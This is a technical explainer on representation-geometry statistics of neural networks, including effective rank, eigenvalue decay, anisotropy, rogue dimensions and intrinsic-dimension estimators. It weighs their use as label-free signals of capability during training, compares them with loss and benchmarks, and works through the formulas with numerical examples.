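# Representation geometry statistics as label-free signals of capability during training

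## What is measured, and what it is hoped to show

Representation geometry statistics are numbers that describe the shape of a neural network's internal activity. To compute one, a researcher feeds the network a fixed set of inputs, records the internal vector it produces for each input, and measures how those vectors are spread out. Common examples are effective rank (a soft count of the directions the vectors use), anisotropy (how unevenly they use them) and intrinsic dimension (how many coordinates it takes to locate one vector among the rest). These statistics are label-free because computing them does not require the correct answers for the inputs.

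A developer training a large model wants to know what it can do, preferably while training is still running and before the model gains an ability that calls for precautions. Developers usually rely on tests with answer keys, which are expensive and incomplete. Geometry statistics are of interest because, if the shape of the internal vectors changed dependably as a model became more able, a developer could follow its progress from unlabelled data alone.

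### Hidden states and the cloud they form

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, transforms it using adjustable weights, and passes the new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for an input is called the hidden state, or representation, of that input at that layer. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one such list, or vector, per token.

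Researchers who want a single vector for a whole passage often take the one for the last token. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) give two main reasons for this choice in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. At the final layer, that vector directly determines the model's next-token prediction, and it draws on everything earlier in the passage.

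Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. Each input would be a point on a sheet of graph paper, and a few thousand sentences would make a cloud of points. If the cloud were round, both directions would matter about equally. If it were long and thin, you could locate a point almost exactly from its position along the length. The points might instead follow a curve that winds across the page. They would then spread in both directions, but a single coordinate, the distance along the curve, would still locate each one.

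The same descriptions apply to real hidden states, which have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, trained five small networks on eight tasks such as sorting, addition and multiplication, and took the final-layer vectors of 200 inputs per task. The vectors had 128 to 768 coordinates, depending on the network. Very early in training, the vectors for modular arithmetic (arithmetic on a clock face) collapsed to an effective rank of about 2 in all five networks, regardless of width.

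The shape of a network's representations is not enough to determine whether its outputs are correct. If someone randomly shuffled the vectors among the inputs, so that a question about chess received the vector for a recipe, every statistic would keep its value because the set of points would be the same, but the later layers would produce nonsense. Any link between geometry and capability therefore depends on how networks happen to develop under ordinary training, and researchers have to establish it by experiment.

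### Training, checkpoints and the loss

Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it further with examples of good responses and with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as giving the model its knowledge and post-training as letting the model access it.

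During either stage, developers can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A researcher can later load a checkpoint and run it as if training had stopped there. Most large developers keep their checkpoints private. Much of the public research relies on Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose developers released intermediate checkpoints. Pythia has 154 checkpoints for each model.

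The number that training pushes down is the loss. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate" as the next token. Take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every other token in the text, and average the results:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token *i* | the tokens before it)

A token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, 2.30 if the probability was one tenth, and nothing if the model predicted it with certainty. Perplexity is the exponential of this average and carries the same information.

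Computing a language model's loss requires no human labels, because the text itself supplies the correct next token. Being label-free therefore gives a geometric statistic no advantage over the loss for language models. A classifier trained on labelled photographs is different, because its loss depends on the labels.

### Benchmarks and their costs

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. MMLU, for instance, contains multiple-choice examination questions on 57 topics, with four options each, so that pure guessing scores 25%. Benchmarks measure ability more directly than anything else discussed here, and every geometric statistic has to prove itself against them. They have several costs:

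- Somebody has to write the questions and the answer key. On specialist subjects that means paying experts.
- Questions leak onto the web and from there into training text. After such contamination, a high score may reflect memory.
- The score depends on how the tester asks, a problem known as elicitation. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected examples. Prompting a model to write out its intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only once training had used about 10²³ arithmetic operations. A tester who picks an unsuitable way of asking may record an ability as missing when it is there.
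- A benchmark covers only the abilities that somebody thought to test. Wei and colleagues observed that researchers probably do not know the full range of tasks that language models can perform from a few examples.

These costs are rising as models become more capable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

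A geometric statistic requires no answer key, but someone still has to choose the inputs. This leaves a version of the coverage problem, because vectors collected from random web text may reveal little about chemistry or code. To address this, Billa built a separate diagnostic set for each ability, which gives a more specific reading but again requires knowing in advance what to look for. A change in a general-purpose statistic also doesn't identify which ability is changing.

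### Emergence, and what counts as a jump

Forecasting a jump in ability requires defining one. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One of their examples was three-digit addition, on which the GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero until the models reached 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most such jumps came from the scoring, because all-or-nothing marks and small test sets can make steady improvement look sudden.

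If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, the chance that it gets all *L* tokens of an answer right is roughly *p* to the power *L*. For a five-token answer, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the score from 3% to 17% to 59%. At 3%, the model will more often than not get every question wrong on a 20-question test, and the ability will look absent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

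That did not explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) scored MMLU by the probability the model gave to the correct option. This measure is continuous, so it can show small gains, but it still stayed flat before it climbed. The Brier score, also continuous, did improve during the flat stretch, though Du and colleagues did not take that as a sure sign of progress on the task.

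Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes. Studies of geometry during training follow one model across its checkpoints, and each study has to set its own threshold for emergence. Billa dates emergence to the first training step at which accuracy passes 10% and stays above it for at least five checkpoints in a row, on tasks where guessing scores below 1%. Raising the threshold to 50% shifted the dates by less than 15% on the harder tasks, which suggests that accuracy rose steeply enough on those tasks for the exact threshold not to matter much. With a slower rise, it would matter a great deal, and the choice of threshold could determine whether there appears to be a "warning" at all.

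### Three claims that need different evidence

Papers and commentary on this subject often slide between three claims.

The ranking claim is that ordering finished models by a geometric statistic roughly matches ordering them by ability. To test it, a researcher measures the statistic and a benchmark score once for each of many trained models, then calculates the correlation between the two. If the claim holds, the statistic can help someone choose among models when labelled data is scarce. The correlation would not show when any of those models acquired its abilities.

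The tracking claim is that the statistic and the ability move together over a single training run. The evidence is a series of checkpoints, and it is easy to over-read because many things change during training. The step count rises, the loss falls and the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) follows a schedule, so almost any two curves will correlate to some degree. Li and colleagues, for example, saw the vectors collapse onto a few directions at the start of pretraining, while the learning rate was ramping up. A statistic that really tracks ability could stand in for a benchmark, but if both move at the same step, it gives the developer no advance warning.

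Only the warning claim, that the statistic changes before the ability does, would give advance notice of a jump in ability. Testing it requires knowing the training step at which each change happened, with checkpoints close enough together to tell which came first. Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps at the start of training but only every 2,000 steps after step 50,000, so a lead of less than 2,000 steps in that later period would go undetected. A fair test also has to count changes in geometry that were not followed by a jump, and jumps that had no earlier change in geometry.

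A statistic can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. It might rank finished models well but reach its final value long before the interesting abilities appear. It might also dip once before a jump in ability and otherwise be unrelated to it, which would make it useful as a warning but not for ranking models. In Billa's results, for example, effective rank usually changed before accuracy did on the harder algorithmic tasks, but on Pythia it did not consistently lead accuracy on individual tasks. Billa describes the work as "not a prediction tool".

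### The loss as the baseline to beat

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers across the industry should compare models by their loss, expressed as perplexity, and base shared safety standards on it (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures for 13 models tested on the same unpublished code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from those figures that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

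The best-controlled evidence for loss as a signal of capability comes from Du and colleagues. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks throughout training. At equal loss, models of different sizes scored equally well. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on the general-knowledge quiz TriviaQA, where −1 would be perfect, and −0.804 on MMLU, the weakest correlation of the twelve. A further 28 smaller models, each trained from scratch, showed the same relationship.

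In a setting like that, a geometric statistic can hardly improve on the loss, at least for ranking and tracking. But the loss does have gaps.

One hoped-for use of these statistics is forecasting. In Du and colleagues' models, MMLU and three other benchmarks stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of one in nine for the correct token. They found this threshold by running the benchmarks. If no model has yet shown an ability, nothing in the loss curve indicates the loss at which it will appear.

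The loss is also hard to compare between developers. The agreement Du and colleagues found depends on their keeping the training text, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the architecture fixed. Developers can also manipulate the loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

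The largest gap in what pretraining loss measures is post-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) looks for the same effect in 19 open-weight reasoning models released over 18 months. At a fixed loss, their scores on a combined capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best open models overall.

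Li and colleagues found that effective rank behaves differently from the loss. While the loss fell almost steadily through pretraining, effective rank dropped, then grew, then shrank again, and some kinds of post-training raised it while others lowered it. But a quantity can differ from the loss without indicating capability, as the learning-rate schedule does. A stricter test is to compare models or checkpoints with matching losses and see whether the geometric statistic still separates the more able from the less able.

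## Effective rank, eigenvalue decay and anisotropy

Effective rank and the decay exponent both summarise the spectrum, which measures how much the representations vary along each principal direction. Anisotropy has two common definitions, one of which depends on the mean of the representations, which the centred spectrum leaves out. Papers also compute these statistics differently, so two values with the same name may not be comparable.

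### From a table of vectors to a spectrum

The usual calculation has five steps:

1. Stack the vectors for N inputs, each with d coordinates, as the rows of a matrix X. With 200 inputs and 768 coordinates, X has 200 rows and 768 columns.
2. Centre the data by subtracting each column's average from every entry in that column. The middle of the cloud then lies at the origin.
3. Compute the covariance matrix, C = XᵀX/N. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries show how strongly pairs of coordinates rise and fall together.
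4. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of C. The eigenvectors are the cloud's own axes. The first points in the direction of greatest variation, the next in the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along axis *i*.
5. Divide each eigenvalue by the total to get its share of the variance, pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλ, and combine the shares into one number.

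Li and colleagues compute the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Many other papers compute the singular values of X directly. For centred data, the singular value for axis *i* is σᵢ = √(Nλᵢ). It is proportional to the cloud's spread along that axis, while the eigenvalue is proportional to the square of the spread.

Rotating the whole cloud or multiplying every vector by the same constant does not change the shares. Statistics computed from the shares therefore describe the cloud's proportions, not its size or orientation.

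### Counting the directions in use

Suppose a layer has four coordinates, and the variances along the cloud's axes are 14, 4, 1 and 1. The total is 20, so the shares are 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. Three common formulas turn these shares into a count of directions:

- Stable rank = Σλ/λ₁ = 1/0.70 = 1.43. This is the total variance divided by the variance along the longest axis.
- Participation ratio = (Σλ)²/Σλ² = 1/(0.70² + 0.20² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 1.87.
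- Effective rank = exp(−Σ p ln p) = exp(0.871) = 2.39. The quantity −Σ p ln p is the Shannon entropy of the shares. It is zero when one direction has all the variance, and highest when every direction has the same amount.

He and Ozay (2022) introduced NE-Sum for vision models in *Exploring the Gap between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning*. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) point out in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* that NE-Sum is identical to stable rank on centred data.

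If the variance were split equally among *k* directions, all three formulas would return exactly *k*. They disagree on uneven spectra because they give different weight to the largest shares. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial written for psychologists, derives them from one formula, based on what statisticians call Rényi entropy:

D(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

Setting q = 2 gives the participation ratio. The formula becomes the effective rank as q approaches 1 and the stable rank as q goes to infinity. At q = 0 it counts the directions with nonzero variance, which is the ordinary rank (4 in the example). *Information-Theoretic Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation*, by Kuznetsov, Butakov and colleagues, also places rank, effective rank and NE-Sum in one family.

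The larger q is, the less the smaller directions count. If the variances in the example changed to 14, 2, 2 and 2, the effective rank would rise from 2.39 to 2.56, but the stable rank would stay at 1.43 because the longest axis still has 70% of the variance. For this reason, Del Giudice recommends effective rank for general use and considers stable rank too insensitive for most purposes. The participation ratio lies between the two, but Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that small samples bias it heavily.

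None of these counts measures how many directions you could safely discard. The example cloud has an effective rank of 2.39 but extends in all four directions. Del Giudice describes a three-dimensional ellipsoid that has exactly two effective dimensions but looks nothing like a flat disc.

### Eigenvalues or singular values

*The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) introduced effective rank for signal processing, where engineers needed a version of matrix rank that could change smoothly. It defines the effective rank of any matrix as the exponential of the entropy of its singular values, normalized to sum to 1. The paper's example is a matrix of the same kind as a covariance matrix, for which singular values and eigenvalues are equal.

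The effective rank of a representation depends on whether it is computed from the covariance matrix C or from X itself. With C, the shares are the variance shares, and the effective rank in the example is 2.39. With X, the singular values are proportional to √14, √4, √1 and √1, so the shares are 0.48, 0.26, 0.13 and 0.13, and the effective rank is 3.42.

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *RankMe*, chose X:

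RankMe(X) = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ), with sᵢ = σᵢ/Σσ + ε

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite when a singular value is zero. Arputharaj and colleagues also use singular values, as does *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026). Li and colleagues use eigenvalues but also call the result RankMe.

Taking square roots makes the shares more even, so the singular-value version is always at least as large as the eigenvalue version. No fixed formula converts one to the other, and they can rank two clouds in opposite orders. Suppose cloud A has its variance split equally between two directions, while cloud B has 90% in one direction and 1% in each of ten others. The eigenvalue version gives 2.00 for A and 1.74 for B, while the singular-value version gives 2.00 and 6.52.

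If A and B were successive checkpoints of one model, the representations would appear to contract under the eigenvalue version and expand under the singular-value version. Anyone comparing the phases that Li and colleagues report with the collapses that Billa reports must first recompute both with the same formula.

### The decay exponent

The decay exponent, which papers write as α or alpha-ReQ, describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink from one axis to the next. It assumes that the spectrum follows a power law:

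λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

If α is 0, every axis has the same variance. If α is 1, the tenth axis has a tenth of the variance of the first, and if α is 2, it has a hundredth. To estimate α, a researcher plots the logarithm of each eigenvalue against the logarithm of its position in the list, fits a straight line, and reverses the sign of the slope. A larger α means fewer axes hold most of the variance, so α usually falls when effective rank rises.

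Real spectra are often not straight on such a plot. In vision models with about 1,000 coordinates, Arputharaj and colleagues found spectra that stayed fairly flat for most of their length and then dropped sharply. The slope of such a curve depends on where you measure it. For example, if 1,000 eigenvalues fall in equal steps from 1,000 to 1, the exponent is 0.01 around the 10th eigenvalue, 1.0 around the 500th, and 8.9 around the 900th.

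Researchers therefore have to choose which part of the spectrum to fit. This choice can reverse a paper's conclusion, so the fitting range needs to be reported with α. Arputharaj and colleagues left out the first few eigenvalues and the last tenth. Leaving out the last fifth instead made almost no difference, but stopping the fit halfway along the spectrum changed the correlation between α and accuracy on a set of flower photographs from about +0.3 to about −0.3, both statistically significant. They found no clear theoretical reason to prefer one range.

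### How the statistics respond to a known spectrum

Arputharaj and colleagues generated artificial spectra to see how the statistics behave when nothing else varies. They used power laws with α from −2 to 2 and 100 to 5,000 coordinates, and sorted each list from largest to smallest. After sorting, a negative α produces the flat-then-steep shape they had seen in real models.

RankMe and NE-Sum both peaked at α = 0, where all eigenvalues are equal, but near that peak NE-Sum changed steeply and RankMe hardly at all. With 1,000 coordinates, for instance, raising α from 0 to 0.1 cuts NE-Sum from 1,000 to about 557 but RankMe only to about 999, so a researcher tracking only RankMe would miss the change.

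They also tested the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one. It responded most to extreme spectra and was uninformative near α = 0. Because it uses only those two singular values, it is the same for α and −α, so it cannot distinguish a cloud with a few dominant directions from one that is nearly round apart from a few very thin directions.

Width complicates matters further. Applying the formulas to a power law with α = 1 gives these values:

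| Statistic | 100 coordinates | 5,000 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank (NE-Sum) | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| Participation ratio | 16 | 50 |
| Effective rank from eigenvalues | 40 | 487 |
| Effective rank from singular values (RankMe) | 84 | 3,820 |

The two spectra decay at the same rate, but every count is higher for the wider network. Some researchers correct for this by dividing by the number of coordinates. Arputharaj and colleagues found that the correction works when α is zero or negative, because RankMe and NE-Sum then grow in proportion to width. When α is positive, they grow more slowly than the width, so dividing gives the wider network a lower score. In the table, RankMe falls from 84% of the width to 76%, and stable rank from 5% to 0.2%.

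As Li and colleagues note, the exponent does not have this problem, provided the spectrum is a power law. Width is fixed within a training run, so the problem affects comparisons between models but not between checkpoints of the same run.

### Anisotropy and distance from the origin

One definition of anisotropy, used in *Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning* (2024), is the largest squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. On centred data, this is the largest variance share, which is 0.70 in the example. The ratio is also the reciprocal of the stable rank, so high anisotropy in this sense means low stable rank.

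Research on language models more often uses average cosine similarity. The cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v* is

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of *u*. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The researcher draws many random pairs of tokens, computes the cosine for each pair, and averages. A high average means that the vectors lie in a narrow cone.

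The average cosine depends on the cloud's position as well as its shape. The example cloud is symmetrical around the origin, so its average cosine is zero. Adding 13.4 to the last coordinate of every vector moves the cloud without changing its shape, so the spectrum and effective rank after centring stay the same. But all the vectors now point roughly the same way, and the average cosine rises to about 0.90.

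The average cosine can also be low when the effective rank is low. A needle-shaped cloud centred on the origin has an effective rank close to 1, but half its vectors point one way and half the other, so the average cosine is close to zero. The average cosine is therefore no evidence of whether the effective rank is high or low.

Skipping the centring step mixes the two properties. The cloud's distance from the origin then appears in the spectrum as one very large singular value, and the shifted cloud's effective rank, computed from singular values, drops from 3.42 to 2.61 even though its shape has not changed. Li and colleagues assume centred vectors, but Billa does not mention centring when describing the RankMe calculation, which is another reason not to compare their figures directly.

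### Rogue dimensions

A few coordinates can produce most of the average cosine. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine, which is a sum over coordinates, into each coordinate's contribution. They did this for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which have 768 coordinates per layer, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia.

In GPT-2's final layer, the average cosine similarity was 0.885, and three coordinates contributed 97% of it. In XLNet's eleventh layer, it was 0.981, and a single coordinate contributed more than 99%. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions. Their values are far from zero and vary more than those of the other coordinates. One coordinate in XLNet's final layer had an average value of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

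Rogue dimensions also determined which pairs of tokens looked similar. When the researchers removed one coordinate from XLNet's final layer and recomputed the cosine similarities, the new values explained only 3% of the variation in the old ones. For Word2Vec, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, they explained over 99%.

To test whether the model relied on the coordinates that dominated the cosine, Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The dominant coordinates were not the ones that affected the predictions most. A change in average cosine during training could therefore come from one or two coordinates that have little effect on what the model can do.

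To correct this, they standardise the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarity then agreed better with people's judgements of word similarity. Centring alone would remove the offset but leave the unusually large variance, which can also dominate the covariance spectrum. Standardising corrects both, but it replaces the covariance matrix with a correlation matrix, which gives every coordinate equal weight. Effective ranks computed from the two matrices are therefore not comparable.

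### Partition-function isotropy

A third measure, partition-function isotropy, asks whether the vectors are spread evenly around the origin. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, give it as

I = min Z(c) / max Z(c), with Z(c) = Σ exp(c · wᵢ)

Here the wᵢ are the vectors, and *c* runs through the eigenvectors of WᵀW, where W is the matrix with the wᵢ as its rows. Z(c) is large when many vectors have large positive components along *c*. If Z(c) is about the same for every *c*, I is close to 1.

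Unlike effective rank and average cosine, this measure depends on vector length. If all the vectors were identical and had length 5, the measure would be 0.007, which correctly indicates an extremely uneven arrangement. If the same vectors had length 0.01, it would be 0.99.

Kulkarni and colleagues mainly applied these formulas to the unembedding matrix, the weights that convert the final hidden state into a score for each possible next token. Across the 108 small language models they trained, isotropy stayed within a narrow range and was largely unrelated to the other measures. Average cosine consistently tracked effective rank, so it added little information. These results describe the weights, and the geometry of a model's hidden states can be quite different.

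### Should an able model use more directions or fewer?

Two plausible arguments lead to opposite predictions about the sign of any relationship between these statistics and ability.

The argument for spreading representations over more directions comes from Cover's theorem, a 1965 result about separating points into classes. If four points sit at the corners of a square and opposite corners share a label, no straight line separates the two classes. Adding a third coordinate that lifts one class above the page lets a plane separate them. Garrido and colleagues use this reasoning to motivate RankMe, arguing that representations that spread over more directions should let a simple classifier make more distinctions. On this view, effective rank should rise with ability and α should fall.

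Li and colleagues provide some direct evidence that low-variance directions matter. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance in OLMo-2 7B's representations, the model's accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice test, fell from 0.970 to 0.155. Removing only those ten barely changed the score. A model may therefore depend on directions that barely affect stable rank.

But effective rank also counts directions that contain noise. Adding random noise to every vector would raise it without adding anything useful, and Arputharaj and colleagues suspect that this limits RankMe as a measure of quality. Garrido and colleagues themselves describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and advise comparing ranks only between runs of the same training method.

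A network that has solved a problem may use fewer directions because it can discard whatever the problem does not require. In modular arithmetic, for example, the numbers can be arranged on a circle, as on a clock face, and a circle needs only two directions. The early collapse to an effective rank of about 2 in Billa's networks is consistent with this argument, and Billa suggests that the low point reflects the minimum number of dimensions the task requires.

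The match is weaker evidence for that interpretation than it seems. For multiplication, the low point rose with the size of the network, although the task was the same. The collapse also happened within the first 1,000 steps, but the networks needed 3,500 to 6,500 steps to learn modular arithmetic at medium difficulty, so the low point cannot be the shape of the finished solution. Li and colleagues observed that language models' task performance improved while their representations were contracting, which supports the compactness argument better, though it is only a correlation.

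On a middle view, representations are best when α is close to 1. Arputharaj and colleagues trace this view to earlier work by Agrawal and colleagues, whose argument draws on a theoretical result for linear models with infinitely many dimensions. If the view held for real networks, raising α would help until it was close to 1 and then do harm, so a simple correlation would not capture the relationship.

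The two main arguments are compatible if they refer to different kinds of dimension. A curve that winds through ten directions can have an effective rank near 10 but an intrinsic dimension of 1. A network could spread its representations over many directions, which helps a classifier, while keeping them on a simple curved surface. The pooled results from Arputharaj and colleagues' 260 vision models give this some support, since accuracy tended to rise with RankMe and fall with intrinsic dimension.

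Because there are plausible arguments for both a positive and a negative correlation, a researcher can explain almost any correlation after the fact. A result is much more convincing if the researcher stated the expected sign, the formula and the fitting range before looking at the accuracy scores.

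## Intrinsic dimension and its estimators

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the data, even if the data lie on a curved surface, whereas effective rank counts only linear directions. Researchers cannot read intrinsic dimension from the spectrum, so they estimate it from the distances between neighbouring points. The estimates depend heavily on how far apart those neighbours are, and in high dimensions they fall well below the true value.

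### Coordinates on a curved surface

In *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) estimated an intrinsic dimension of 3.5 for about 600 pictures of a single face, each made of 4,096 pixels. Only the pose and the lighting varied, and the accepted number of underlying variables was three.

Intrinsic dimension can be far lower than effective rank. For example, the ten-coordinate vector (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, ..., cos 5t, sin 5t) traces a closed loop as the angle t goes once around the circle. The coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so the effective rank is exactly 10, the highest possible. The intrinsic dimension is 1, because t alone determines each point on the loop.

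Intrinsic dimension can also be higher than effective rank. The earlier four-coordinate example cloud has an effective rank of 2.39 but an intrinsic dimension of 4, because the exact definition of intrinsic dimension counts thin directions in full.

That definition rests on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Count the points within a short distance r of some point x. If doubling r doubles the count, the points lie along a curve. If it multiplies the count by four they lie on a surface, and if by eight they fill a volume. In general the count grows as r to the power d. The pointwise dimension at x is the value of d as r shrinks to zero:

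d(x) = lim (r → 0) of ln P(x, r) / ln r

where P(x, r) is the probability that a randomly drawn point lies within r of x.

Research on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular task) uses "intrinsic dimension" to mean the smallest number of adjustable parameters with which training nearly matches the result of adjusting every weight. This measure counts parameters rather than coordinates of hidden states, so it is not interchangeable with the intrinsic dimension of representations.

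### TwoNN: two distances per point

Facco and colleagues' estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distance r₁ from each point to its nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to its second nearest. It works from their ratio, μ = r₂/r₁. The derivation is short:

1. Assume that the density of points is roughly constant around x, out to the second neighbour.
2. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂.
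3. A smaller ball of radius r₂/m has a fraction (1/m)^d of the volume. The nearest neighbour lies inside it with that probability, and whenever it does, μ is greater than m. So P(μ > m) = m^(−d), which statisticians call a Pareto law with exponent d.
4. Under this law, the average of ln μ is 1/d. Averaging over N points and inverting gives the estimate:

d = N / Σ ln μᵢ

The ratio of the two distances does not depend on density, because packing the points more tightly shrinks both distances by the same factor. It does depend on dimension. On a line, the second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first for half of all points. In ten dimensions, this is true for only about one point in a thousand, because nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. Ratios close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension.

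Suppose five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.35 and 1.60. The logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.182, 0.300 and 0.470, which add up to 1.097, so the estimate is 5/1.097, or about 4.6. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) replaces N with N − 1 to remove a bias, which gives 3.6. The correction is large here only because there are five points. With 200 points, the random error is about 7% of the estimate and the correction hardly matters.

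Facco and colleagues estimated the dimension by fitting a line instead of using this formula. They plotted −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, where F is the fraction of ratios no larger than μ, and took the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin. They also discarded the largest tenth of the ratios. On 2,500 points from a Swiss roll (a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions), the estimate was 2.01 with or without these ratios. On a 20-dimensional cloud with many extreme outliers, discarding them changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16. TwoNN estimates in two papers may therefore differ because the largest ratios were discarded in only one of them.

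Moving or rotating the cloud, or multiplying every vector by the same constant, leaves the ratios unchanged. Centring only moves the cloud, so it doesn't affect them, though it can greatly change the average cosine. Standardising each coordinate separately or scaling every vector to the same length does change the ratios.

### Using more distant neighbours

An older estimator, which Levina and Bickel (2004) introduced in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, uses the k nearest neighbours of each point. If Tᵢ is the distance to the i-th neighbour, the estimate at x is

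d(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ ln(Tₖ/Tᵢ) ]⁻¹, with i running from 1 to k − 1

When k is 2, the estimate at a single point is 1/ln μ. A larger k reduces the random error but requires the density to be roughly constant out to the k-th neighbour.

Levina and Bickel averaged the local estimates from all the points to get a single value. As Denti and colleagues explain, MacKay and Ghahramani later pointed out that the theoretically correct method is to average the reciprocals and invert the result. For the five ratios above, averaging the local estimates gives 8.4 instead of 4.6. The gap shrinks as k grows, and under ideal conditions it is about 6% when k is 20.

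Gride, which Denti and colleagues proposed, also uses a single ratio per point, but takes it from neighbours further out. Typically one neighbour has twice the rank of the other, such as the 100th and the 200th. The ratio follows a more complicated law than the Pareto, so Gride must search numerically for the value of d that makes the observed ratios most likely. Gride is the same as TwoNN when it uses the first and second neighbours. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) explains that going further out helps because noise no longer dominates at a large enough distance.

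Denti and colleagues showed this with 5,000 points on a spiral in three dimensions. One variable determines each point's position along the spiral, but they added random noise to all three coordinates.

| Estimator | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TwoNN, all 5,000 points | 2.99 | 2.91 to 3.08 |
| TwoNN, a random 0.1% of the points | 1.71 | 0.69 to 4.37 |
| Gride, 2nd and 4th neighbours | 3.01 | 2.95 to 3.07 |
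| Gride, 100th and 200th | 2.70 | 2.69 to 2.71 |
| Gride, 250th and 500th | 1.56 | 1.56 to 1.56 |
| Gride, 750th and 1,500th | 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |

At small scales the noise fills all three dimensions, while at larger scales only the spiral is visible. Thinning out the data also pushes neighbours apart, as the TwoNN result on 0.1% of the points shows, but it leaves so few points that the estimate is almost useless. Gride's narrow intervals measure only random error. The estimate of 2.70 is precise at its scale, but the interval doesn't show whether that scale is sensible.

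### Choosing a scale

The usual advice is to compute the estimate at many scales and look for a plateau, a range of scales over which it stays about the same. Facco and colleagues found a plateau at an estimate of 2 for a flat sheet with slight noise in 20 other directions. They interpret the estimate at the plateau as the number of "soft" directions, those in which the data vary by a meaningful amount.

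A falling curve is harder to interpret because estimates fall with distance both as noise has less effect and as neighbourhoods become too large for the sample. On noise-free cubes of up to ten dimensions, Denti and colleagues' estimates dropped towards 1 as the neighbourhoods grew to cover most of the data.

Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, found no plateau in two collections of handwritten digits. Their method chooses a separate neighbourhood for each point, enlarging it until a statistical test detects a change in density. It estimated a dimension of 13.5 on 70,000 digit images, compared with 15.2 from TwoNN, and 8.1 on a smaller collection, compared with 10.4. They warn that quoting an intrinsic dimension without its scale can mislead.

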